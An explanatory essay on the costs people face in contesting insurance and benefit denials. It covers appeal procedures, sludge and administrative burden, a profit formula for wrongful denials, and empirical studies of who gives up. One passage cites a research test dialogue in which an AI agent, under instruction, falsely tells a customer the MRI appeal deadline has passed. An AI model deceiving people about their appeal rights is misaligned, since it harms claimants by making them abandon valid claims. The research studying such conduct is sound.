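# AI systems that profit from the costs people face in contesting decisions

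## What it costs to contest a decision, and who gains when people give up

Insurers, benefits agencies and large companies decide millions of claims every year, and software makes or prepares many of those decisions. When a decision is wrong, the person can usually contest it through a complaint, a dispute, an appeal, an outside review or a lawsuit. Contesting takes time, money and learning, and it often brings delay and distress. Together, these burdens are the contest cost. Many people with valid claims give up instead of taking them on, and the organization that refused them may then keep money it owed. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from health insurance in the United States.

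KFF Health News' *She Struggled To Get a Lifesaving Drug* describes a fairly ordinary case. Margaret Hvatum, a 70-year-old part-time professor near St. Louis, has a weakened immune system and had relied for more than a decade on Hizentra, a medicine made of antibodies from donated plasma. At the start of 2026 she switched to a new insurer, Humana, which refused to pay for the drug because her old insurer's approval had not carried over. Without insurance, a 28-day supply costs $8,141.94. She missed several weekly doses, and on January 30 she went to an emergency room with an infection and stayed overnight. Humana refused to pay for that too, saying she had not been sick enough for a hospital. In March she was hospitalized with a stroke, and Humana refused to pay for that stay as well. Hvatum appealed all three denials, and Humana reversed them.

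Denials like these are common. In a January 2026 poll, a third of insured adults said an insurer had refused within the past two years to cover something their doctor prescribed, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. Hvatum was unusual in persisting. Carrie Graham, who directs a Medicare policy program at Georgetown University, told KFF's newsroom, KFF Health News, that relatively few people appeal because "it's an exhausting process." Someone with less stamina than Hvatum might well have paid or gone without.

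Her first denial came through prior authorization, an insurer's requirement that it approve a treatment before paying for it. Humana covered her through Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government's insurance mainly for people over 65. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member. As Graham explained, the insurer profits when it spends less on a member's care over the year than the government pays it. Roughly 35 million people, more than half of those eligible, chose such a plan in 2026. Many disputes with these plans concern post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay, either in a nursing or rehabilitation facility or at home. Insurers can review that care while it is still going on, so a denial may cut a stay short. Humana defends prior authorization as a check that protects patients' safety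 and taxpayers' money, and some requests should be denied.

### The steps of a contest

Private health plans in the US must follow a set sequence when a patient contests a denial. Medicare has its own procedures, as does Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. The deadlines below come from two pages of the federal government's consumer guide, *Internal appeals* and *External Review*, and from the Department of Health and Human Services' training slides, *Internal Claims and Appeals and the External Review Process Overview* (2024).

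| Step | Time the patient has to file | Time the other side has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Varies by plan | 15 days for prior authorization, 30 days for care already received, 72 hours if urgent |
| Internal appeal | 180 days after the denial notice | 30 days for care not yet received, 60 days for care already received, 72 hours if urgent |
| External review | 4 months after the insurer's final denial | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent |

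When an insurer refuses a claim, federal rules require it to send a notice. According to HHS, the notice must include the specific reason for the denial, the denial code and its meaning, the plan provision or clinical judgment behind the denial, and the patient's appeal rights. But the insurer can leave out the full clinical explanation if it offers to send it free on request, so a patient may have to write for the explanation before knowing what to argue in an appeal.

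Jan Anderson, a retired finance executive, spent a night in an Arizona hospital in April 2025 after a sudden loss of memory. KFF Health News' *After Her Bout of Amnesia, a $59,000 Billing Dispute Wouldn’t Go Away* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Under federal law, her insurer, Molina, should have covered the emergency stay as if the hospital were in its network. The hospital had never taken her insurance details, so it first billed her as uninsured. The bill was for $15,312.43 after an "insurance adjustment" of $43,868.57, although Molina had paid nothing. The hospital later sent her a notice stating that she was not a Molina member. Molina told her by phone that it was processing the claim, then denied it for lack of authorization. Meanwhile, Molina's explanation of benefits, the statement an insurer sends after handling a claim, listed her share as $0.00. She complained to members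 of Congress and to insurance regulators in two states. The charges stayed open for a year, until a reporter's questions prompted Molina to start an internal review and the hospital to promise her by phone that she would owe nothing.

Anderson at least knew that something was wrong. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) say that appeals are rare partly because patients have difficulty understanding their explanation-of-benefits letters.

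In an internal appeal, the insurer reconsiders its own denial, using reviewers who must have no conflict of interest. A patient can file with little more than a name, a claim number and an insurance ID, but to win may need a doctor's letter, the criteria the plan applied, copies of everything sent and received, and notes of each phone call with the date and the name and title of whoever answered. The claim file, which is the insurer's record of the case, also helps and can include internal correspondence, case notes and recordings of calls. Some patients have overturned denials with recordings that showed company staff introducing the mistake. According to ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*, most people facing a denial have a right to their claim file and should receive it within 30 days. But a health lawyer quoted in *Health Insurance Claim Denied?* (Miller, Rucker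 and Armstrong, 2023) said that "most people have no idea how to get it." Group plans, such as those covering an employer's staff, may also require two internal appeals before anyone outside the company looks at the case.

External review sends the denial to an independent organization whose decision binds the insurer, and it costs the patient $25 at most. Reviewers take disputes about medical judgment, experimental treatment, retroactive cancellation or surprise bills, but the federal process generally excludes disputes that are only about the contract's wording or the person's eligibility. Patients therefore have to work out what kind of dispute they have before they know whether they can use external review. Under the minimum standards for state programs, they then have five business days to send further evidence.

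A patient who files all the paperwork on the first possible day can still wait 90 days for approval of a treatment (15, then 30, then 45) and 135 days for repayment of a bill. Urgent cases move much faster, and patients in those cases can ask for internal and external review at the same time. Everyone else goes without the care or pays for it while they wait.

People can then go to court, but few do. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists cost, time and ignorance of one's legal rights as barriers to suing over a government decision made by algorithm. It also draws on reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group, about state agencies that never told people of a decision, explained it badly or gave too little information on how to appeal. Any of these failures may keep someone from contesting the decision at all.

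Outside insurance and government, there may be no appeal process at all. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users about the removal of posts and accounts. Some platforms had no review process, and many of the 230 users who did appeal reported getting no instructions or no reply. Lyons and colleagues call the ability to contest a decision "contestability", and it comes in degrees. Anderson could turn to an insurer, two regulators and a federal statute, but for a year she could not get a clear answer about what she owed.

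### Administrative burden, sludge and attrition

Scholars have several names for the friction in these procedures, each covering something different, and the oldest in this literature is administrative burden. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey 2014) starts from a definition of it as a person's experience of policy as onerous, and divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs come from finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to get it. Compliance costs are the forms, the documents and the replies to official demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and a sense of lost control over one's affairs. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan 2025) keeps the same division. Both works concern the state, but the categories fit a private insurer well enough. Anderson had to learn what her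 benefits statement meant, make the calls and file the complaints, and she had, in her words, "almost $60,000 hanging over my head."

A burden in this sense depends on the person who bears it, so the same form can be a small nuisance for one claimant and an insurmountable barrier for another. Moynihan and colleagues point out that requirements that look minor and defensible to an administrator can dramatically affect the people who face them. They don't treat burdens as bad in themselves, because many serve a legitimate purpose, such as checking a claim. Red tape, by contrast, has no legitimate purpose under the dominant academic definition.

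Sludge, by contrast, describes the procedure. The word grew out of "nudge", the term that the economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein used for arranging choices so that people choose better without losing any options. In *Nudge, not sludge*, Thaler (2018) applied the new word to "nudging for evil", and he told Quartz that sludge was defined by "friction and bad intentions." Sunstein's later book drops the intentions and defines sludge as "frictions that separate people from what they want to get" (quoted in Newall, 2022). Newall, who compares the rival definitions in *What is sludge?*, prefers a broader term that covers every technique for steering people into choices that leave them worse off. He objects that Sunstein's version leaves out manipulation that works without friction and includes delays that do people good, such as one that stops an impulsive act.

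Those are reasonable complaints about a general theory of manipulation. Sunstein's version is still more practical for denied claims, because an outsider can see that a company accepts refund requests only by mail but can rarely tell why.

The result is attrition, the loss of valid claims because people drop out at some step. According to the publisher's description of Sunstein's *Sludge*, when faced with sludge, "people just give up" and lose a visa, a job or medical help they should have received. In the earlier example of the mail-only refund, the rule is sludge, the trouble of finding the address, printing the form and getting to a post office is administrative burden, and attrition is the loss of valid claims from customers who never mailed the form. Customers who gave up but were owed nothing don't count, which makes attrition hard to measure because nobody has ruled on the abandoned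 claims.

### Error, gain and tuning

People arguing about automated denials tend to conflate three claims: that a system makes mistakes, that its owner gains from the mistakes nobody corrects, and that someone has tuned the system to make more of them. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Error is the easiest to find, and it takes a different form in each kind of software. A fixed rule does the same thing whenever its conditions hold, however absurd the result. KFF Health News (2026) reported on an insurance cancellation over a debt of cents. A person named Hill protested, "No human would do this!" A predictive model estimates an outcome from patterns in past cases, so it can also learn the mistakes in those cases. A language-model agent, built on AI that produces text, can read a file, hold a conversation and take steps such as sending a letter, but it can write fluent but false statements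 while doing so.

Predictive models are the clearest example of how errors can persist without anyone wanting them to. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, and her colleagues explain that a model trained on an insurer's old decisions treats even wrongful denials as correct. Mello warned in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that such a tool could "replicate a bad human system." The researchers also see benefits, above all faster approval of clear-cut requests.

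Who gains from a mistake depends on who holds the money afterward. Suppose an insurer's software makes errors in both directions. When it wrongly approves a claim, the insurer pays, and an auditor can find the loss in its accounts. When it wrongly denies one, the insurer learns of the mistake only if the patient or doctor contests it. The errors that get corrected are therefore mostly those that lose the insurer money. A manager who has never heard of a wrongful denial can see spending fall and sincerely conclude that the new software works. The company ends the year with money that belonged to its members, even though nobody had bad intentions and the process therefore contains no sludge by Thaler's definition.

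The gain is uncertain, and its size depends on how many people contest and what an untreated illness costs later. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, says in Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* (2026) that an insurer saves the price of a treatment the patient never gets, but that a patient who then ends up in the hospital can be very expensive. Yaver adds that Americans change insurers every few years, so the later bill may fall on a competitor. In Hvatum's case, the later bill came within weeks. A week of Hizentra costs about $2,000 at the uninsured price, and the charges for her January hospital stay, which Humana first refused and then agreed to cover, were more than $18,000. Insurers seldom pay list prices, and the link between the missed doses and the infection is Hvatum's own judgment, but denying the Hizentra may well have lost Humana money.

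Tuning is a stronger charge than merely gaining from errors. It means that someone sets a threshold, chooses a target or picks among versions of a system so that it makes more of the profitable errors. The two can be hard to tell apart. A company that keeps whichever version cuts spending most, and never checks whether the denials were right, may end up with more wrongful denials even though nobody asked for them.

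Outsiders can reread a sample of files to show that decisions were wrong, and trace the money to show who gained. To show that someone tuned the system to refuse too many people, they generally need to see the settings, targets or internal messages, which seldom leave the company except through a lawsuit or an official investigation. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a federal case in which the Department of Labor alleged that a large claims administrator had automatically denied claims in bulk, without reviewing whether each treatment was medically necessary. The case ended in a settlement and a fund to compensate patients for improper denials. The allegation, if true, establishes that the company let a machine refuse people without checking, but the public record leaves open whether anyone had set the machine to refuse too many.

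## When denying a valid claim pays

An organization can estimate whether denying a valid claim will cost it less than paying. The calculation below uses one rule for the claimant and one formula for the decision-maker, neither of which depends on motive.

### The claimant's choice

A claimant contests a denial if their perceived chance of winning, times the value at stake, exceeds the contest cost, k, which includes money, time and distress. Someone with a valid claim to $1,000 who expects to win nine times in ten should contest if k is less than $900. If the same person has heard that appeals rarely work and guesses their chance is one in five, the limit drops to $200. Organizations therefore face fewer contests when contesting is hard or when people underestimate their chances, and a vague denial letter can have both effects.

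An organization may have reasons to keep a denial letter vague. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that a company may not want people to discover the error behind an automated decision, because it could then lose their trust or become liable.

The two sides may also have different things at stake. An insurer that refuses to cover a drug saves its price, while the patient may lose her health. That gives sick people more reason to contest the refusal, but illness also makes the forms and phone calls harder.

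Real people follow the rule only loosely. In the experiment reported in *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), participants competed for school places under several assignment rules, some of which allowed appeals. They used appeals systematically but imperfectly. Even under the strict version, some participants missed places they had the better claim to, partly because not everyone with a good case appealed.

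### The decision-maker's gain

For the organization, the average gain from denying a valid claim, compared with paying it at once, is

G = V(1 − aw) − a(c + wF) − d

The organization keeps the value of the claim, V, unless the claimant contests the denial and wins. If a fraction a of claimants contest and a fraction w of those win, it keeps V(1 − aw) on average. Each denial costs d to issue, each contest costs c to handle, whoever wins, and each reversal adds a penalty, F.

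| Term | Meaning | What automation can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the claim | Little, though software can select claims by size |
| a | Share of denials that people contest | Change it by making contests harder or easier, and predict it for each person |
| w | Share of contests that succeed | Predict it for each claim |
| c | Cost of handling a contest | Lower it by sorting files and drafting replies |
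| F | Penalty on each reversal | Nothing directly, since law or contract sets it |
| d | Cost of issuing the denial | Lower it to almost nothing |

In a hypothetical case, a valid claim is worth $1,000, one in ten claimants contests a denial, and nine in ten of those contests succeed. Each denial costs $5 to issue, each contest costs $100 to handle, and there is no penalty for wrongful denials. For each claim it denies, the organization keeps an average of $910, spends $5 on the denial and an average of $10 on contests, and gains $895. If the other figures stayed the same, wrongful denials would remain profitable until 99.5 percent of claimants contested them.

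In this example, each percentage point off the contest rate adds $10 to the gain per denial. A procedure annoying enough to cut the rate from 10 percent to 5 would raise the gain to $945. Software can have the same effect without changing the official procedure. In a test dialogue from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a customer asks to appeal the denial of an MRI scan, and an AI agent falsely replies that the deadline has passed. A customer who believes this sees no chance of winning and gives up. The dialogue comes from a condition labelled "instructed", so it is evidence of what such an agent can do, not of how insurers' agents behave.

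Cheaper denials matter most for small claims. Suppose the claim is worth $30 and a, w, c and F stay as before. The company gains $17.30 by refusing it, before the cost of issuing the denial. If the denial takes $25 of an employee's time, the company is better off paying the claim. If software issues the denial for $1, the company gains $16.30 by refusing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Commitment and Nitpicky Behaviors in Insurance* that insurers often leave small claims alone because scrutinizing them costs more than it saves, and that some insurers use AI to settle them within 30 seconds. Automation makes small claims cheaper to pay, but where it also makes them cheaper to scrutinize, they lose some of the protection that staff costs gave them.

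### What prediction adds

So far every claimant has been equally likely to contest. Now suppose that half contest 40 percent of the time and the other half only 2 percent, and that each reversal brings a $5,000 penalty. The other numbers from the $1,000 example are unchanged.

| Whose valid claims the organization denies | Share who contest | Average gain per denied claim |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 21% | −$160 |
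| Only those of people likely to contest | 40% | −$1,205 |
| Only those of people unlikely to contest | 2% | $885 |

If an organization cannot tell who is likely to contest a denial, denying 1,000 valid claims loses it $160,000, so it has a reason to prevent wrongful denials. If it can tell, it pays the people likely to contest and denies the other 500, gaining $885 per denied claim, or $442,500 in total.

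The selective policy also looks better from outside. Denying everyone leads to about 189 reversals, while denying only the half less likely to contest a denial leads to about nine. A regulator who counted reversals might conclude that the organization had become much more accurate, even though it still wrongly refused 500 people.

Denying valid claims can be profitable even when the predictions are quite poor. With these numbers, a denial is profitable whenever the person's chance of contesting is below about 18 percent. The organization would still profit slightly if 40 percent of the people the software marked as unlikely to contest were in fact in the persistent group. A system set to minimize total costs, including appeals and penalties, could sort people the same way using any data that correlate with persistence, even if no one built it for that purpose. There is evidence that at least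 one health insurer explored predicting appeals.

Software may also be able to forecast whether an appeal would succeed. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) sets language models the task of predicting the outcome from a summary of the case. Often the summary is not enough, because the outcome depends on the state, the contract or the medical history. For example, a denial might be overturned under Medicare's rules but upheld under New York Medicaid's. Other summaries do allow effective predictions.

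The paper's purpose is to improve access to justice, and a forecast that a denial is almost certainly wrong gives a patient a better reason to appeal. An insurer could use the same forecast to find valid claims that are hard to prove. If only one contest in ten succeeded, the insurer would gain $715 a claim by denying the persistent group in the example, instead of losing $1,205.

### A complaints department that sorts customers

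Companies could sort customers by persistence long before they had predictive software. One way is to limit how much the first person who answers the phone can pay. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) analyzes this arrangement with a game-theoretic model, in which each side chooses its best move given what the other will do. A dissatisfied customer who wants more than the first agent can offer must escalate to a manager, which takes more time and causes more annoyance. At each level, the customer weighs the current offer against the trouble of seeking a better one.

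Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that the first agent can offer a $20 credit, that a manager would pay the full loss, and that reaching the manager is $40 worth of trouble for the customer. A customer with a $50 loss would net only $10 by escalating, so she takes the credit and the company saves $30. A customer with a $200 loss escalates. Someone with a false claim has little reason to escalate, because a manager would probably catch it. Dukes and Zhu find that tiers screen out both minor and illegitimate claims, and their main result is that a company can earn more with tiers than without them.

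The result holds even if a company treats customers who persist fairly. In an early version of the work, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, Dukes (2016) looked for the structure that minimizes payouts while the company still honors legitimate complaints. A tiered structure was best, but only if customers found escalation enough of a hassle. Greater hassle led to higher prices and profits. Companies gave first-level agents more authority for more expensive products, presumably because a customer with a large loss would escalate anyway.

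The researchers interviewed call center managers and, according to their article *Why is customer service so bad?*, examined incentives at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. One call center in India, which served a seller of language-learning products, forbade first-level agents to give refunds. The agents told callers who insisted on a refund to phone the US headquarters during business hours.

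But the researchers did not independently measure customer service across industries, as the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020) explains. So the model shows that hassle can be profitable, but not how much of it exists for that reason. Some queues are unintended, because calls arrive at random and no company can staff perfectly for them. Others may exist simply because companies are trying to save money. Tenumah, a critic of customer service interviewed by Fortune (2024), says that most companies see customer service as a cost with no upside.

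Dukes and Zhu describe chatbots that take the first-level role in this structure and pass a caller to a human only when the software detects enough anger. In *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay* (2019), they say such systems monitor the tone and pace of a caller's voice for signs that the customer may leave. This is a crude version of the prediction in the $5,000 example. The company pays the customers who would otherwise cost it money and gives less to a polite customer with an equally good claim.

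### When competition and reputation help

A company that mistreats customers may lose them, which limits how much it can gain from hassling them. Dukes and Zhu expect more tiers in markets with little competition, such as cable television and air travel. According to a summary from the University of Minnesota, companies that need customers to stay for years use fewer tiers and give more redress, though they probably raise prices to cover the cost. Zhu told the Star Tribune that Amazon was offering good service while it built its market position, and predicted service would get worse once the company focused on profit.

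Reputation restrains a company only if customers notice how it treats them and can act on it. Tenumah compares customer service to trash collection, because nobody chooses a neighborhood for its trash collection but people may leave if it stops. If the comparison holds, companies can provide poor service without driving customers away, as long as it isn't disastrous.

A further difficulty with insurance is that customers buy the policy long before they learn how the company handles claims. In a model by Chen and colleagues, an insurer sells a policy, a customer suffers a loss and reports it truthfully, and the insurer then decides how hard to look for reasons to pay less. This scrutiny, which they call "nitpicking", costs the insurer money, and the cost rises steeply as the cuts to the payout get deeper. The insurer therefore reduces the payout until cutting further would cost more than it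 saved, so large claims attract more nitpicking than small ones.

In the model, customers expect this. They regard the policy as a gamble and choose less coverage at a lower premium, so the insurer earns less profit than if it could make a binding promise to pay. Such a promise would end nitpicking and lead customers to buy full coverage. But if insurers can't make one, each gains by cutting a claim once the loss has happened, even though all of them would have done better had customers trusted them. Chen and colleagues find similar results under perfect competition.

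The conclusion depends on customers foreseeing the cuts. Those who don't will pay full price for coverage that is worth less, and the insurer gains both at the sale and at the claim.

### Friction as a way to screen claims

In a serious defence of friction, *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) argued that a benefits program can do more good if people must put up with something unpleasant to qualify. The paper used the term "ordeal" for a burden that does nobody any direct good. In its example, a payment would give one eligible person 100 units of well-being and another only 10. An ordeal that reduces well-being by 11 units would deter the second person but not the first.

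However, the ordeal reduces well-being from the 110 units produced by two payments to the 89 produced by one. The program therefore increases total well-being only if the money it saves can produce more than 21 units elsewhere.

Ordeals work best when they burden the people who most need help the least. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a Medicaid rule that covered certain care only in a hospital. President Reagan waived it for a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the rule might still be efficient on average, because most people in great medical need would rather be in a hospital anyway and so lose nothing. In *Strategic sorting* (2020), Zeckhauser applies the same reasoning to waiting times, the most common ordeal in health care.

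An ordeal sorts people by how much they would benefit, and both people in the example were eligible. But an insurer must pay a valid claim however much the money matters to the customer. Anyone defending friction in claims therefore has to show that it separates valid claims from invalid ones.

The cost of contesting a denial can separate valid claims from invalid ones under the right conditions. Suppose that people with valid $1,000 claims expect to win 90 percent of the time and people with invalid ones 10 percent of the time. If everyone faces the same cost, any cost between $100 and $900 leads only people with valid claims to contest. But a sick person with a valid claim may face a cost of $1,200 and give up, while an experienced cheat may face a cost of $50 and contest. People with valid claims may also give up because they don't know how strong their claims are.

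Nichols and Zeckhauser's own condition is that the burden must fall much more heavily on impostors than on the people a program means to help. They add that, in practice, some impostors will always get through and some intended recipients will miss out. *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits* presents a model in which complexity is a by-product of checking claims. In that model, even the best possible programs are complex, miss some eligible people and make some wrong decisions.

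It also matters who keeps the savings. The government in Nichols and Zeckhauser's paper spends them on larger payments to people in need. An insurer can keep them as profit unless competition or regulation forces it to lower premiums.

A more surprising defence is that letting insurers underpay honest claims can help limit fraud. In Bourgeon and Picard's model (*Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, 2012), checking claims costs money, so an insurer would have no reason to check if nobody cheated. Cheating would then pay, so some fraud persists unless the insurer can commit to checking regardless. The chance to reduce payments on honest claims gives the insurer another reason to check.

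Suppose one customer in ten has an accident, the policy pays $2,000, and checking a claim costs $200. If the insurer always pays honest claims in full, Bourgeon and Picard's formula implies that about 1.2 percent of customers without an accident will file a false claim. If the insurer can reduce its payments on the honest claims it checks by an average of 10 percent, or $200, the savings cover the cost of each check and fraud disappears. In the published version (2014), they conclude that some nitpicking is good for society when fraud is a concern.

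That conclusion assumes that customers are fully rational, know about the trimming and pay a lower premium in return. It also assumes that trimming costs the insurer nothing and that the insurer can commit in advance to how much it will trim. Chen and colleagues drop these last two assumptions. When they let the insurer commit to checking claims but not to how much it trims them, fraud disappears but the insurer still trims honest claims. They doubt that fraud explains most disputes in practice. Of 136,232 complaints about US property and casualty insurers from 2005 to 2011, about 73 percent concerned claim settlements, and nearly 60 percent of these ended in the customer's favor. However, people with strong cases may have been more likely to complain.

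### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula covers one claim at a time and leaves out what the customer does next. If a wrongful denial makes one customer in five leave, and each would have brought in $2,000 of future profit, the $895 gain shrinks to $495. An untreated illness may also cost the insurer more later, as Yaver pointed out. But a chronically ill member may cost an insurer more than the premiums bring in, and then the insurer also gains when the member leaves.

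The formula also omits lawsuits. Its penalty applies only when someone contests a denial and wins, whereas a class action can recover money for people who never complained. If a company expects to pay damages on all its wrongful denials, the cost no longer depends on a, and targeting people who are unlikely to complain protects it much less. However, many consumer contracts bar class actions, and few people will sue alone over $1,000.

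Regulators can also make wrongful denials less profitable by penalizing them. Bourgeon and Picard (2020), in *Insurance law and incomplete contracts*, find conditions under which customers should bear the burden of proof in coverage disputes, provided that insurers face sanctions for bad faith. A large enough penalty can remove the gain from wrongful denials, but if it applies only to reversals, it also gives the organization more reason to discourage appeals against the denials it still issues. In the earlier example, a $5,000 penalty raises the value of each percentage point off the contest rate from $10 to $55 per denial.

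In health care, the provider can often appeal as well as the patient. A hospital that has already treated someone wants to be paid, and its billing staff handle denials every day. If hospitals' appeals raised the contest rate in the first example from 10 percent to 60 percent, the gain from a wrongful denial would fall from $895 to $395, even without a penalty. This protection is uneven, because a provider may not bother to appeal a small claim and has less money at stake when the insurer refuses a treatment in advance.

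The formula also treats a claim as either paid or denied, but an organization can delay instead. Holding $1,000 for 135 days at 5 percent interest earns only about $18, but some people will give up while they wait. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) describes a similar shift in a simulation of medical providers choosing which patients to accept. When turning patients away became costly, the providers put off the complex cases instead. In one setting, the deferral rate was about 32 percentage points higher for complex patients than for simple ones. The simulation concerns providers, not insurers, but an insurer could respond the same way to a rule that penalizes only outright denials.

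## Who gives up, and why

Economists have tested several times whether friction really screens out people with weaker claims or less need, mostly in US public programs.

### Benefits offices and food assistance

Staff at Social Security Administration field offices help people apply for disability benefits. They go through the forms, collect medical records and forward the file to state examiners, who decide whether the person is disabled. Closing an office therefore makes applying harder but leaves the medical standard unchanged. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) used 118 closings as a natural experiment, comparing areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

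Applications fell by 10 percent after a closing, and the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16 percent. Both effects lasted at least two years. The number of recipients fell more than the number of applications, whereas it should have fallen less if closings had mainly put off people with weak claims. In the comparison areas, about 55 of every 100 applicants eventually won benefits. The estimates imply that after a closing, only 90 people would apply for every 100 who would have before, and about 46 of those 90, or 51 percent, would win.

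Deshpande and Li also sorted applicants by how their cases ended, as a rough measure of how severe their disabilities were.

| Outcome of the case | Fall in applications after a closing |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 4.8% |
| Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, recovery expected or possible | 17% |
| Approved at first, recovery not expected | 3.3% |

The largest fall was among people who would have had to contest a denial to win. This comparison assumes that office closings did not change how a given person's case would end. If closings also led some applicants to drop their appeals, the data would count them as never approved, and the 34 percent would include people with valid claims who either abandoned their appeals or never applied.

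People without a high school diploma were also more discouraged than college graduates (14 percent versus 5 percent), and people who had earned under $5,000 a year were more discouraged than those who had earned above $25,000 (11 percent versus 4 percent). Applicants over 50 were less discouraged than younger ones.

The added trouble was fairly small. Driving to the nearest open office took about ten minutes longer, the wait there grew by about five minutes, and staff took three more days to process an application. Deshpande and Li attribute over half of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices and only 4 percent to the longer drive. People behaved as if an hour of their time were worth $100, although the average applicant had earned about $15,000 a year. Something besides the lost time probably kept them away, perhaps confusion or discouragement.

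Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society $5.40 for every $1 of benefit, using the government's own standard of disability. If only the most severely disabled people deserve benefits, however, the closings did more good than harm, because very few of those people gave up.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested the effect of making it easier to apply for benefits. They randomly divided about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania into three groups. Everyone was on Medicaid and so probably qualified for food assistance through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), but had not enrolled. The first group got no mailings. The second got a letter and a reminder postcard with a notice that they probably qualified and a state phone number to call. The third got almost the same mailings, but with the number of a nonprofit whose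 staff filled out the application and helped callers gather documents. After nine months, 6 percent of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who got only information and 18 percent of those who were also offered help.

The extra people who enrolled were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted. They qualified for smaller benefits and had fewer hospital visits and chronic diseases. On its face, this supports the screening defence, since the barriers kept out people who needed the money less. *Who Is Screened Out?* mentions a similar result from Indonesia, where Alatas and colleagues (2016) found that requiring households to apply for a welfare program in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, mostly screened out the better-off.

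But about 75 percent of applications succeeded in each of the three Pennsylvania groups. Lowering the barriers brought in many more applications, and they were just as likely to be valid. Validity is what matters for a denied insurance claim. In the two US studies, friction worsened the mix of valid and invalid claims in the disability program and seems to have made no difference to it in SNAP.

The Pennsylvania barriers did not reliably favor the neediest people either. About 70 percent of those who received a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also estimate that people, especially needier ones, underestimate what they would gain by applying. In the theory of ordeals, by contrast, people who stay away have weighed the benefit correctly and decided it was not worth the trouble.

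### The best case for friction

The strongest evidence in favor of friction comes from prior authorization for prescription drugs. Medicare's drug program, Part D, assigns many low-income members to a plan at random if they do not choose one. These members pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so a plan can't discourage them with high prices, but it can require a doctor to fill out a form before it covers an expensive drug. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) compared people in the same region and year whose plans happened to have different rules for the same drug.

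Requiring authorization cut the share of people who used a drug by 26.9 percent and spending on it by 21.9 percent. About half of the lost use moved to another drug of the same type, and the rest was not replaced. Brot and colleagues used a model of drug demand to estimate that the restrictions in force from 2007 to 2015 saved $96 per member per year, or 3.6 percent of drug spending. They calculated the cost of the paperwork, about $10, from earlier studies because they could not observe it directly.

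This large return undercuts the common complaint that prior authorization wastes more than it saves. But the return depends on which drugs insurers restrict. They mostly restricted expensive drugs that few people take. If they had required authorization for every drug, the paperwork would have cost more than the restrictions saved.

It is harder to say whether patients lost more than the program saved. Brot and colleagues estimated how much patients valued the drugs they went without, using the drug purchases of similar people who did face prices. If the restrictions deterred only the patients who valued a drug least, the loss was about $56 per member per year, and the restrictions were worth having. If they deterred patients at random, the loss was about $207, more than twice the savings. The estimates of health effects were too imprecise to settle the question.

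The evidence on who went without is mixed. Authorization had less effect on types of drugs with large known benefits, such as heart drugs and antidepressants, which is what a good screen should do. But it had more effect on older and non-white patients, and on people with chronic conditions. The sickest patients were more likely to get a substitute. Another drug replaced 78.6 percent of the lost use among patients with five or more chronic conditions, compared with 37.9 percent among those with none.

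Many patients who went without their medication may never have received a denial. Brot and colleagues cite a survey in which 83 percent of authorization requests began only after the patient had tried to fill the prescription. They suggest that some patients learn of the requirement at the pharmacy and never go back to the doctor. These patients have no denial to appeal, so counts of denials and appeals leave them out.

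Prior authorization may screen better than a distant benefits office because it makes doctors give relevant information, such as what the patient has already tried and why a cheaper drug won't do. Brot and colleagues cite work on physical therapy by Gandhi and Shi (2024), which suggests that most of the benefit of such rules comes from checking requests and little from the burden itself. If so, the savings justify asking doctors good questions, but not making the answers hard to submit.

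### When doctors give up

Doctors' offices also give up on some denials, though the staff who contest them usually know the billing codes and have done it many times before. In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues followed the exchanges between doctors and insurers after 90 million visits from 2013 to 2015. Doctors were more likely to resubmit a refused claim when more money was at stake and when they had a better chance of collecting it, much as the simple rule for claimants predicts.

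| Payer | Claims at least partly denied at first | Share of a visit's value lost to billing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 24% | 17.6% |
| Medicare | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Private insurance | 4.1% | 2.4% |

The losses include money that doctors never collected and the cost of pursuing it. Medicaid also pays doctors less to begin with, so losing a sixth of the payment hurts them more.

Dunn and colleagues tracked doctors who moved between states to see whether billing hassle drives them away from Medicaid. Where billing problems consumed about 10 percentage points more of a visit's value, a doctor was 0.8 points less likely to accept Medicaid patients. A typical difference in pay between states had a slightly smaller effect, 0.6 points. Both effects were larger when they compared clinics that the same medical group ran in different states, but there pay had the bigger effect, at 2.2 points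 against 1.5 for hassle.

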